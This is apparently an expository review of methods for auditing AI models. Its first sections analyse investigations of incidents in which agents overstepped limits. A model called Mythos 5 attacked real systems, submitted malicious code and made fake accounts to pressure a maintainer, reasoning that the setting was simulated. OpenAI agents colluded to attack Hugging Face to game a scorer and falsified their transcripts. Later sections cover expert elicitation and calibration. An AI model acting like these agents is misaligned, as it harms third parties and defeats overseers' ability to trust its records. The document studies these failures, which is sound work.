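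Results from both tools suggest that Mythos 5 was less sure than it sounded that its environment was simulated. The T-lens found raised scores for words of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The model explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the NLA text indicated that something was real, although the surrounding reasoning did not.

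Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own, with good reason. An agent can be unsure about many things, such as whether its next command will work, and any of them could raise the score for "probably". The NLA figure also lacks a comparison like the one Anthropic made for the T-lens. If NLAs reported something as real in 15% of such actions during a run that never left the simulation, only four percentage points of the 19% would need explaining. An interpretability specialist could measure that rate on ordinary exercises.

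The word "real" is also ambiguous. In Anthropic's examples, NLA text describes a "real" payment page, a "real" and funded wallet and a "real" database. In security work, a real database can mean one that works, rather than a decoy or an empty shell, and a simulated company may well have a working database. Other passages are harder to read this way, such as one stating that the network is real. A security specialist who hadn't seen the model's own reasoning could sort all 44 passages by whether "real" means "outside the exercise" or "it works". Nothing in the assessment indicates that anyone did this.

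Anthropic also used NLAs to look for rationalisation, meaning constructing excuses to carry on. It counted a signal only if at least three out of five NLA descriptions of an answer contained it at some length. It found such signals in 103 (4%) of the 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless. But Mythos 5 does argue in those answers that the environment is simulated, so an NLA description of the model as "building a justification" may only summarise the text, without revealing anything hidden behind it.

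The research model offers a slightly better test. In 210 answers, it said it wouldn't attack a real target and then continued the task anyway. Ten of these contained a rationalisation signal, while Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. This is the right comparison, but the second group may have been small. If it consisted of the 15 answers left over from the same question, a rate of 10 in 210 would give nearly an even chance of finding none by luck.

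The interpretability results therefore don't establish that Mythos 5 secretly knew it was attacking real systems. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was aware of being dishonest, and reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The evidence for biased reasoning and recklessness comes mainly from the questioning and the resampling. The activations are consistent with that evidence but add little to it.

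### AISI's incident and the problem of testing in simulations

In AISI's case, the internet access was intentional. AISI's *Incident Report* says that it gives models this access and switches off some safety filters to see what they can do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

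When the incident became public in August, AISI's researchers were not yet sure at what point the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI and Anthropic then investigated separately and published on the same day in October. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in a simulation and questioned the model about it. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Results were similar for other companies' models.

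This is valuable support for Anthropic's September findings because it comes from another team and another incident. But recreated tests have a flaw, because a model that calls one a simulation is right. In Anthropic's own recreation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had described the situation as fake in some way. Newer models might behave better because of improved training, or because they recognise tests and behave well in them. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on this point.

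Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. This rule is sensible because Mythos 5's statements about whether its situation was real had little effect on its actions. Auditors who follow it could still misjudge a model that has correctly recognised a clumsy test. A security specialist could reduce that risk by checking the simulation beforehand for mistakes that would reveal it as one.

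### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation at OpenAI involved outsiders from the start, but they had much less access to the model. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at the company's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had planned for two days and invited them back twice when their data proved incomplete. They took no payment. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their account, but the investigators could state whether any redaction was important to their conclusions.

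Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, covering the models involved, their instructions, their main actions, their reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test itself encouraged the behaviour. Their remit did not include how far the agents had got into the companies' systems or the quality of OpenAI's response.

About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake. They wanted the automatic scorer to record a success anyway, and hoped that Hugging Face held information about how the scorer worked.

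Even what the agents did was hard to establish. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. To check for gaps, they drew 100 messages at random from the board, looked for the agent that had written each one, and estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity there. But about 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified. All the cases they found were small and obvious experiments, though they could not rule out subtler ones. A transcript is therefore not enough when the agent can tamper with it. Forensic specialists could compare it with logs from machines the agent never controlled, but Wijk and colleagues had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request each dataset.

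The agents' stated beliefs were clearer than Claude's. They often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and one reasoned that it should continue anyway because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. These statements deserve more weight than Mythos 5's claims about a simulation, because an agent looking for an excuse might write that nobody real will get hurt but has no obvious reason to write that it is breaking the rules. The agents also showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, even while they experimented with falsifying records of their actions. Very few considered alerting a human, and none did.

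Some of the agents' beliefs were false. The agents wanted to alter their transcripts because they thought the scorer would read them for signs of cheating. OpenAI used no such scorer. Interpretability tools might have shown that the agents sincerely believed in it, but to learn that they were wrong, the investigators had to ask staff who knew how OpenAI ran the test.

Wijk and colleagues could not test what drove the agents. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model that they could not query, so they could not ask follow-up questions, resample its responses or study its activations. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't query it either. Their table of motives comes from an AI analysis of the agents' written reasoning that they had no time to inspect carefully. It lists 97 of 100 agents as wanting access to the scorer or information about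 it. They describe their heavy reliance on AI analysts as a limitation, and say they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones.

### METR's wider list of questions

METR had earlier proposed what an independent investigation should cover after an incident like this, and six of the seven questions at OpenAI closely match that proposal. Wijk and colleagues name three topics from it that they had to leave out:

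- whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training and what could correct it

Anthropic's September assessment addresses parts of all three, which shows how much this work depends on access. Anthropic automatically searched roughly 481 million transcripts for a pattern and found no further incidents of similar or greater severity. It also used resampling and recreated tests to examine how the models behave when circumstances change, though mostly with variations on the same attacks.

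The search for a cause in training was less conclusive, but it identified one decision that Anthropic now calls a mistake. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had practised on tasks designed to teach it limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. Staff found the other version more usable, and Anthropic released that one. In a later experiment, Anthropic gave a half-trained copy a broader set of these tasks. The copy's median score for biased reasoning fell from 6 to 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, while the released model scored 4. This suggests that the tasks help, but it doesn't show that leaving them out caused the PyPI incident.

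Outsiders could not have learned about that decision from transcripts, but they have no incentive to play it down. Anthropic disclosed the decision voluntarily, but it also chose which experiments to run and which results to emphasise. Its July account shows that a company can misread its own model in good faith.

Anthropic has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks, which the two can extend. METR gets transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it. In July, the two were also discussing access to the models, which would let METR repeat the resampling with its own edits. An obvious first test would be to ask fresh copies of Mythos 5 to judge the evidence again, this time with the false prompt included.

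## Drawing out what experts know but do not say

An expert's stated reasons can mislead an audit, much as Mythos 5's stated reasons were a poor guide to what drove its actions. A radiologist may sense that a cue is wrong without being able to say why, or may give a reason that didn't drive the judgement. *Tacit knowledge*, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up in 1966 as "we can know more than we can tell", shows in an expert's performance, but the expert does not or cannot put it into words.

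If the radiologist can't explain why they are uneasy, colleagues may ignore the concern and the shortcut stays in the model. If the radiologist gives the wrong reason, the interpretability specialist may spend weeks testing a cue that didn't cause the unease.

Drug chemists have misjudged what guides their own choices. For *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, Kutchukian and colleagues (2012) had chemists pick promising starting points for drugs from a large set of small molecules, then built a statistical model of each chemist's choices. Seven chemists chose largely by how the rings in a molecule were arranged. Chemists were often unaware of properties that predicted their choices, such as a molecule's size, and overestimated how many properties they used. The models only show correlations, so ring arrangement could stand in for something the chemist did consider.

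### The bottleneck in expert systems

AI developers had trouble with tacit knowledge in the 1970s and 1980s, when they built expert systems, programs that reasoned with if–then rules obtained from specialists. MYCIN, from Stanford University, used several hundred such rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. Getting the rules from doctors was harder than writing the program that applied them. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, called knowledge acquisition the bottleneck of the field.

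One remedy was to run the program on a case and let the specialist object to its answer. Specialists who can't list all their rules can often spot a wrong conclusion and say what it leaves out. The doctors in the pneumonia project likewise explained the asthma rule only after the modellers had shown it to them.

### How much experts leave out

Yates, Feldon and Clark estimate in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills* that experts omit about 70% of the decisions when they describe a complex task. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports an experiment that measured such omissions among surgeons. Three experts taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck, and the researchers compared their lessons with a list of 46 steps drawn up from interviews with three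 other surgeons. On average, the experts left out 71% of the 14 items of clinical knowledge, 51% of the 27 actions and 73% of the 5 decisions.

The researchers then interviewed the same experts. Without prompts, the experts described 44% of the steps, and with prompts they described 66%.

The 73% comes from about 11 omissions out of a possible 15, since there were three experts and five decisions. The list of decisions came from interviews, so it leaves out any decision that no surgeon mentioned, and some omissions may be steps that the expert doesn't take. The experiment is good evidence that simply asking experts isn't enough, but weak evidence for any exact percentage. Even in the prompted interviews, the experts left out a third of the steps.

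### Cognitive task analysis

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out what experts notice and decide while they work. An audit of an intrusion detector could use it as follows:

1. Choose the task, such as deciding whether an alert is a real attack, and learn the basics from manuals and past incidents.
2. Work out which kinds of knowledge the task requires, separating facts and actions from decisions.
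3. Draw out that knowledge from several analysts. *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* lists the usual ways: observation, thinking aloud, interviews with probing questions and reviews of critical incidents.
4. Write down each decision with the cues that lead to it, and have the analysts correct the result.
5. Turn the result into tests of the model, such as cues that should change its answer and cues that shouldn't.

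The prompts in the third step matter most. In the *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, interviewers go through an operation step by step and ask for missing information, examples of good and bad performance, and errors the surgeon has made or seen. The framework typically calls for more than 15 experts and three to six months. Few audits have that many experts or that much time, so auditors would have to concentrate on the few decisions where a mistake by the model would do the most harm.

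The critical decision method is a form of cognitive task analysis that starts from one difficult case the expert handled. The expert first tells the story without interruption. The interviewer then builds a timeline and marks the points where the expert's view of the situation changed or where another choice was possible. For each point, the interviewer asks what the expert saw, expected and wanted to achieve. Finally, the interviewer asks "what if" questions, such as what a beginner would have done or what the expert would have concluded if one cue had been missing. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* notes that researchers have used the method with experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care.

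A "what if" question resembles a counterfactual image, except that the expert only imagines the change. Experts who already know a case's outcome can also remember the case as more clear-cut than it was. An auditor should therefore treat the answers as hypotheses and test them by showing the expert new cases with and without the cue.

### Four ways to question an expert

A fixed checklist is quick, gives answers that are easy to count, and prompts experts to mention things they would otherwise leave out. But it misses anything its writer didn't think of, so the dermatologists who compared altered skin images first described what they saw in their own words.

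Free description can reveal a cue nobody expected. But experts tend to leave out what seems obvious to them, and they use different words for the same thing, so someone has to group the terms afterwards. Free description also works poorly for cues that have no name.

In a paired comparison, the expert sees two cases and picks one, for example the X-ray that looks more abnormal. Because the expert doesn't have to give a reason, this method can capture judgements that they can't explain. The auditor then has to work out what the choices depend on, which takes many pairs, or pairs that differ in only one respect.

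When experts think aloud as they work, the auditor learns the order in which they notice things and which ideas they reject. The method works better for a security analyst who spends twenty minutes working through a log than for a radiologist who recognises a fracture at a glance. Talking also slows the work down and may change how the expert does it.

When a doctor distrusts a model's cue but can't say why, paired comparisons are probably the best way to start. If the doctor consistently chooses against the cue, the distrust has a pattern, and free description can then help the doctor name it. A checklist is most useful last, for counting how often the named cue occurs.

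### Learning chemists' preferences from pairs

In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023) used paired comparison on a large scale. Thirty-five chemists at the drug company Novartis saw two molecules at a time and chose the one they would rather pursue early in the search for a drug. The researchers kept the question vague so the chemists would answer quickly and by feel. Earlier studies, which mostly had chemists rate or filter molecules, had found weak agreement. Choung and colleagues attribute this partly to anchoring, in which a person rating items in sequence judges later ones against earlier ones.

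The study began with two trial rounds, in which 9 and then 14 chemists judged 200 pairs of molecules plus 20 repeats. Agreement between chemists, measured by a kappa on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second. Assuming chemists picked each side equally often, this means two chemists chose the same molecule in about 70% of pairs in the first round and 66% in the second. Chemists agreed more often with their own earlier choices, with a kappa of about 0.6.

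In the main study, the chemists judged more than 5,000 further pairs, each seen by only one person. The researchers trained a neural network to give every molecule a score s, so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

As with chess ratings, the gap between two molecules' scores predicts how often the higher-scoring one will be chosen. A molecule that leads by one point should win 73% of its comparisons, and a two-point lead should win 88%. After every 1,000 answers, the team picked new pairs for which the network's predictions were most uncertain. The chemists' gut feelings had a pattern that a model could learn. The network's AUC for predicting their choices rose from 0.60 with 1,000 pairs to over 0.74 with 5,000, and was still rising.

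It is less clear that chemists had no words for the pattern. The correlation between the score and any single standard property stayed below about 0.4, and Choung and colleagues conclude that the score adds something existing measures lack. But weak correlations can add up. Seven uncorrelated properties, each with a correlation of 0.35 with the score, would together account for 86% of its variation. The network's inputs also included many standard properties. A better test would be to predict the score from all the named properties at once and measure how much of the variation they leave unexplained.

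The score can also help put a preference into words. Choung and colleagues looked for molecules that passed Novartis's written rules but that the network scored badly. They described four of them, in terms such as "complex" or "flexible with many different features". This is much like labelling a sparse autoencoder's features from their strongest examples. In an audit, the chemists themselves could look at the extreme cases and try to name what they had been avoiding.

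The study didn't test whether the preferred molecules made better drugs, so an auditor could use such a score to find where a model differs from chemists' preferences, but not to decide which is right.

### Teaching grandmasters an idea without a name

All these methods assume that the expert already has the knowledge. The hardest case is a feature the field has no word for, because even a perfect interview won't produce one. Chess is a good test because AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, plays better than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts could be predicted from AlphaZero's activations, although the program had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that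 human players lack.

They represented a concept as a direction v in the activations. Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the one it preferred with worse ones and solved

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations t moves into the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is the list at the same point in a worse one. The solution v is a direction along which the preferred continuation scores at least as high as the worse one at every step, and minimising ‖v‖₁ keeps most of its entries at zero. Reversing the inequality finds something the preferred continuation avoids, and neither version needs human labels.

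Most of the resulting directions were of little use, so the team filtered them. To test whether a concept could be taught, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because activations from AlphaZero's games didn't reconstruct them consistently better than activations from human games did. About 17 in every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

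Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names the grandmasters as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, which were presented without names or descriptions. They solved four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, then tried new puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

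| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That looks too small, because 13 whole-number changes with this breakdown give a standard error of at least 0.3 by the usual formula. With the larger error, the gain would probably still not be due to luck alone, but the evidence would be much weaker.

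It is also uncertain what the grandmasters learned. In one position, most players would use a rook to press the attack on an exposed king, but AlphaZero pulls its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. A grandmaster who sees several such solutions may just start looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level are less prone to it. Testing each grandmaster on puzzles from a concept they hadn't studied would help settle the question. The researchers ran a similar comparison on the network they taught, which learned faster from a concept's own positions than from random ones.

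The 2023 version adds that, in the final round, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments but played something else. The scoring counted these answers as failures. An auditor who recorded only final answers would miss ideas the experts had noticed and rejected.

### The same test in medicine and chemistry

For a medical or chemical feature, success would mean that experts who studied examples of it could recognise it in new cases, without seeing the model's answer, better than experts who studied unrelated examples. The feature should also predict something about patients or molecules, because experts who agree with the model could just have learned its mistake.

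*Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues, 2021) describes a system trained to predict survival from tissue slides. Familiar clinical features, such as how far the tumour had spread, accounted for 18% of the variation in its scores. The researchers then used a separate network to sort small image patches into 200 groups by appearance, and these groups accounted for 73–80% of the variation. The group with the highest average risk score showed clusters of abnormal tumour cells next to fat. After pathologists reviewed examples, the team named it the tumour-adipose feature.

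Five people then looked for the feature in 200 patches. The two pathologists were right on 87.0% and 90.5% of them, and the three non-pathologists on 90.0% to 95.5%. People evidently didn't need to be pathologists to recognise the feature, although it took a pathologist to describe it and suggest what it might mean.

In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues tested the feature on 258 patients at a hospital in another country. Two pathologists studied examples, then scored the slides without knowing the patients' outcomes. They agreed in 90% of cases on whether the feature was widespread (a kappa of 0.69). Patients with the widespread feature died at 1.87 times the rate of those without it, after adjusting for cancer stage (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 2.85). Smaller amounts made no clear difference.

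This test is stronger than the chess study in one way, because the pathologists' scores predicted survival, not just the model's output. But it had no comparison group that studied other examples. It also doesn't prove that the survival model uses the feature, since the image groups came from a different network. An auditor could check by editing the fat out of the images and measuring how the risk score changes.

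The machine-found feature resembles a sign that other pathologists had described independently, in which tumour cells touch fat directly with no other tissue in between. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024) reports this sign in 66.9% of 175 published patches showing the machine-found feature and in none of 125 patches without it. Among 138 cancers without direct contact, those with the machine-found feature did not have significantly worse outcomes. The group is small, so an effect could have been missed, but the result suggests that contact with the fat matters more than being near it. If so, the pathologists' own definition was more precise than the one they had learned from the machine.

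A chemistry version could start with the unnamed feature that Cohen and colleagues found firing on three compounds active at opioid receptors. One group of chemists would study molecules that activate this feature, and another would study molecules chosen for an unrelated feature. Both groups would then sort new molecules, and a laboratory would measure how active those molecules are at the receptors. If the first group got better at predicting both the feature and the activity, they would have learned some chemistry from the model. If they could predict only the feature, they would have learned a quirk of the model, and the auditors would have a possible shortcut to investigate.

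## Weighing experts who disagree

The two pathologists who learned to spot the tumour-adipose feature agreed on 90% of patients, and their scores also predicted who would die. A panel of experts can do one without the other. *Agreement* means experts give the same answer. *Calibration* means their stated probabilities match what happens, so about 70% of the things they call 70% likely turn out to be true.

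Suppose a model uses 100 cues, and later tests show that 20 of them are shortcuts. Two radiologists who both give every cue a 90% chance of being a shortcut agree perfectly but are badly calibrated. Now suppose one radiologist gives every cue a 20% chance, while a second gives an 80% chance to 20 cues, 16 of which are shortcuts, and a 5% chance to the other 80, 4 of which are. These two disagree about every cue, yet both are perfectly calibrated. The second radiologist's estimates are far more useful to an auditor because they separate the likely shortcuts from the unlikely ones.

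### Agreement beyond chance

Two doctors who guessed at random would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the doctors agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each doctor gives each answer. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is equal to chance, and negative when it is worse than chance, as it was between ModelDerm and the dermatologists.

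Imagine two doctors judging whether cues are shortcuts, for two models with 100 cues each:

| | Both say "shortcut" | Only doctor A does | Only doctor B does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Second model | 1 | 5 | 5 | 89 |

For the first model, they agree on 80 cues. Each calls half the cues shortcuts, so pₑ = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 and κ = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. For the second model, they agree on 90 cues, but κ is lower. Each calls only 6 cues shortcuts, so pₑ = 0.06² + 0.94² = 0.8872 and κ = 0.0128 / 0.1128, or about 0.11.

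The doctors' 90% agreement comes almost entirely from cues that neither found suspicious. Between them, they called 11 cues shortcuts, but they agreed on only one of those. The pathologists also agreed on 90% of their patients, with a kappa of 0.69, because chance alone would have produced agreement on only about 68%. Kappa therefore depends on how common each answer is, so an audit report should print the whole table of answers alongside it.

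### How far specialists disagree

Pathologists diagnose melanoma by examining tissue under a microscope, and other doctors treat their diagnosis as correct. *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists* reports that when two experienced specialists re-examined 121 growths of pigment cells, their diagnosis differed from the original in 68 cases (kappa 0.48). They diagnosed melanoma in five growths that the first pathologist had called benign. The specialists worked in a team that also considered clinical findings and dermoscopic images, so they may have disagreed with the original diagnoses partly because they had more information.

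Experts agree more when they share a set of categories. In *Dysplastic Nevi and Superficial Borderline Atypical Melanocytic Lesions*, 16 specialists who diagnosed 48 growths reached an average weighted kappa of about 0.7 once researchers had sorted their diagnoses into common classes. Weighted kappa is a measure of agreement that penalises near misses less than large disagreements. *Molecular Biomarkers for Melanoma Screening, Diagnosis and Prognosis* reports that pathologists agree most on growths that are clearly benign or clearly malignant, so auditors tend to need help with the ones in between.

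In *Can Dermoscopy Be Used to Predict if a Melanoma Is In Situ*, seven observers judged from images whether each of 184 melanomas was invasive, meaning it had grown into the deeper skin. Individually, they matched the pathology report 67% to 76% of the time. Always answering "invasive" would have matched it 60% of the time. Questions like this can measure an expert's accuracy because the answers can be checked, although the answer key here is itself a pathologist's judgement.

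### Delphi, IDEA and Sheffield

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. As Lorenz and Fritz (2026) describe it in *Scalable Delphi*, experts read the same briefing and separately write down estimates with their reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates over further rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior professor to sway the others. Three rounds typically take three to four months, and some experts drop out. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) began with 272 experts, and 214 completed all three.

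In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts talk to each other but don't have to agree. Each expert first privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their answers, mainly to share evidence and to check whether they read the question the same way. Finally, they give new private estimates, which the organisers combine.

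Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried a version of IDEA on AI risk in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They told security experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of creating working malware unaided. They then asked how that chance would change if the group had a language model that could solve a given hacking exercise. The experts worked in two separate groups. For the fourth of five exercises, five people's estimates were:

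| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |

Discussion brought estimates closer together within each group, but it widened the gap between the groups' averages from 18 to 25 percentage points. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a capable model would help them a lot. Group B reasoned that real malware development is messier than an isolated exercise. If all the experts had been in one group, the organisers might have mistaken their eventual agreement for evidence that they were right. The organisers also dropped the answers of two experts who had misread the question. In the raw numbers, those misreadings would have looked like disagreement.

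Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 security experts for a later, larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and nine took part. Estimating a single ransomware scenario could require 50 answers from each expert. The researchers gave all nine equal weight. They also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as one might expect of people who know that others disagree. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. The researchers distinguish this from calibration, since the whole group could be far from the truth.

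The Sheffield framework aims for a single answer that the group accepts. Experts practise on a toy problem and declare their interests and evidence. Each then privately states a minimum, a maximum, a median and quartiles, and a facilitator shows everyone the resulting curves. After discussion, the group describes what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing it, so experts can accept the result without giving up their own views.

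*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) compared three ways of combining expert judgements, using a panel that was helping to plan a trial of a test for motor neurone disease. The Sheffield method (SHELF) did better than equal weighting and Cooke's classical model, and all three did better than the individual experts. The study covered only one panel and one topic, so it doesn't settle which method an auditor should choose.

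### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's model gives experts a test and weights them by the result. The test consists of *seed questions*, whose answers the organisers know, or soon will, and the experts don't. For each question the expert states three values, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance that the truth is lower. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below the range, 45% in its lower part, 45% in its upper part and 5% above it. The weight is

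weight = calibration × information

and drops to zero if calibration is below a cut-off. Calleo (2026) gives the formula for calibration in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*:

calibration = P(χ² ≥ T), where T = 2N Σₖ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

N is the number of seed questions, sₖ is the share of true answers that fell in interval k, and pₖ is the share expected there. With four intervals, χ² has three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Information is higher when an expert's ranges are narrower relative to the span of everyone's answers.

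Suppose three security analysts answer ten seed questions. I have assumed their information scores and calculated the rest:

| Analyst | True answers below, lower part, upper part, above | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 69% |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 30% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 0.005 | 1% |

For analyst A, T = 20 × [0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45)] = 1.50, which gives a calibration score of 0.68. Analyst C gave the narrowest ranges but gets almost no weight, because six of the ten true answers fell outside them. In practice, the organisers set the cut-off at the level that gives the combined panel the best score on the seed questions, which often excludes most of the experts.

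A single answer can change these weights substantially. If one of the answers below B's range had fallen just inside it, B's calibration would have been 0.31 and B's weight 58%, the largest of the three.

### Whether weights beat a simple average

Experts often do badly on seed questions, so weighting can pick the best expert on a panel and that expert may still be poor. Calleo recalculated the scores of 453 experts in 45 published studies, and 75% had a calibration score below 0.05. In a study of political violence, all 15 scored experts were below 0.001, yet the model gave one of them 98% of the weight.

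The main test of the weights is *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, in which Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 studies with 4 to 21 experts each. When they scored the panels on the same seed questions that had set the weights, weighting beat a simple average in 32 studies. When they set the weights using 80% of the questions and scored the panels on the rest, weighting did better in 26. Its advantage came from information, which was about twice as high, while its calibration on the new questions was lower than the simple average's. An auditor who mainly wants to avoid surprises might reasonably prefer the simple average, which gives wider, better-calibrated answers.

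Critics object that Cooke's supporters judge the weights by the formula that produced them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes this objection to an earlier result, in which weighting did better in 44 of 45 cases, and adds that the test reused the same seed questions. Other researchers left out one question at a time and got mixed results. In one analysis weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck, and another found no significant difference across 40 studies. Colson and Cooke reply that this method is biased against weighting, because leaving out a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight when the panel has to answer it. Their point is sound, though Cooke is defending a method named after him.

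Two results suggest a simpler option. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) used a simple average of experts' median estimates as its baseline. Performance weighting improved on this baseline by 65%. Averaging the experts' full probability distributions with equal weights, then taking the median of the result, improved on it by 46%, so most of the gain needed no seed questions. Calleo also simulated panels of eight experts, scoring them with a different formula from Cooke's. On new questions, weights with an optimised cut-off gained little or nothing over equal weights, while weights without a cut-off reduced the error by 13–19%.

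### Audit questions with known answers

Seed questions are easier to find in some fields than in others. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that security experts can draw on decades of recorded incidents, while biologists have no comparable database of attacks. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 biology and biosecurity experts about the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Nobody can check their median estimate, which was 0.3% and rose to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting.

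The same experts also made a prediction that could be checked. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they didn't expect models to match the virologists until after 2030, but later tests found that models already had. One wrong prediction doesn't show that their epidemic estimates are wrong, but it is a reason to distrust narrow ranges in forecasts of AI progress. Trials can provide more predictions to check. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasts of a randomised trial that measured how much language models helped novices with laboratory work. After respondents saw the results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk were closer together, but this doesn't show whether the estimates had become more accurate.

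In an audit, the claims about influence and correspondence offer the most seed questions:

| Claim | Possible seed question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | How far will a classifier's output move if a program tints the photograph pink? | Running the model |
| Correspondence, medicine | What share of the dark X-rays came from portable machines? | Hospital records |
| Correspondence, chemistry | How active are these unpublished molecules against the target protein? | Laboratory measurements |
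| Correspondence, security | How many of last month's 500 alerts were real attacks? | Completed investigations |

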